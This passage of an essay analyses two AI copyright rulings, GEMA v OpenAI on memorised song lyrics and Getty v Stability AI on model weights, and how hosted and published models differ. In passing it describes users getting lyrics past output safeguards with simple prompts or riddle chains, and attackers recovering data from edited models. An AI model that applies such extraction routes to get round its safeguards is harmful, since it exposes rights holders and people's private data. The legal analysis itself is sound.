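In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November the Regional Court, LG München I, ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of the lyrics, and gave its reasons in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

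GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, with web search turned off. It returned recognisable but altered versions of the lyrics. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data.

OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked these answers by repeating their prompts and by using customised chatbots told to act as lyrics experts. To show how a user can steer a model, it submitted a list of 13 riddles whose answers, joined together, formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example helped GEMA, since a plain request for the lyrics is nothing like such a list. They also found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence.

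The safeguards OpenAI described to the court suppress output without erasing what its models learned, though OpenAI denied that the models store training texts at all. It said that it adjusts the weights after the main training so that its models don't produce unwanted content, and that it has many other measures against repeating training text. It said it couldn't prevent such output completely, because nobody can reverse the training, and that "unlearning" a particular text isn't possible in the current state of research.

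The chat logs therefore show that OpenAI's general safeguards let these lyrics through in response to ordinary questions, but not how well a block aimed at the nine songs would have worked.

Under German law, a work is copied when it is fixed in a physical form that people can perceive, directly or with technical help. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics in this sense, even though they break the lyrics up into parameters. It compared the models to MP3 files, which discard part of the original sound, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered throughout the file. It was enough that the model could recognisably reproduce the lyrics in its output, and GEMA didn't have to show where in the model they were.

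The order has separate parts for copies in the model and copies in the output. A perfect output filter would comply with the part on outputs but probably not the part on the model. The judges explained that the simple prompts served only to prove that the models had memorised the lyrics, and weren't a condition for finding a copy. On that reasoning, a filter would hide the evidence without removing the copy. A harder case would be a model with edited weights from which a lyric can be recovered only by reading the hidden states. The court didn't have to decide whether reading hidden states counts as technical help.

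The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, but accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an output. That could protect an operator from liability when someone uses elaborate wording to get past a block, though it wouldn't help a person whose private number was revealed that way.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that the court inferred a copy inside the model from short fragments, such as a 25-word chorus, although models memorise through representations spread across many parameters. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* accepts that models can reproduce some training data but rejects the word "storage" for it. The objection about short fragments matters because a few recovered lines don't prove that the model contains the rest of the song. The spread of information across parameters matters less for security, because attackers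 have recovered original answers from edited models without knowing exactly which weights held them.

OpenAI's appeal was still pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court on 31 July 2026, when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that GEMA had also largely won a case against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. In that judgment, which isn't final either, LG München I (2026) prohibited Suno from copying five musical works and the chorus of a sixth without GEMA's consent, including for training in the United States.

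### Getty v Stability AI: a model without copies

The London case had the opposite outcome. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

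The High Court dismissed that claim on 4 November. It found that the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). The court accepted that training on the photographs had changed the weights. But it found that the weights held learned patterns and features, not the visual information in the works (Simkins, *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI*, 2025).

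The two judgments contradict each other less than their results suggest. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, so the London judge didn't have to weigh anything like the chat logs from Munich. Stable Diffusion also generates images, and how much one model memorised is poor evidence of how much another did. Neither judgment supports a general rule that weights do or don't contain their training data.

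Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty's interpretation prevails, a model could be an infringing copy in the UK even if nobody can extract a photograph from it. Proof that an edit had erased information would then be no defence to this type of claim.

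### Hosted services and published weights

OpenAI could repair its name filter within days because the filter ran on its own servers, where one change reached every user. An operator that publishes a model's weights loses that control. The weight file doesn't include the filter, and the operator can publish corrected weights but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

A company that hosts a model with a memory-based edit and later releases the base weights would undo its protection in the same way. An operator that plans to publish a model should therefore deal with private details in the training data or the weights, and test the exact file it will release.

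The law can also treat the two kinds of release differently. Stability offered Stable Diffusion both as a download and as a web service. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the download brought the weights into the UK, because the web service ran on servers abroad. Even if Getty wins its appeal, Stability might avoid liability by offering British users only the web version.

Hosting didn't give OpenAI the same advantage in Munich, because some of the servers holding its models were in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as a ban on storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. Moving the servers might satisfy such an order, but the model would still be able to produce the same lyrics.
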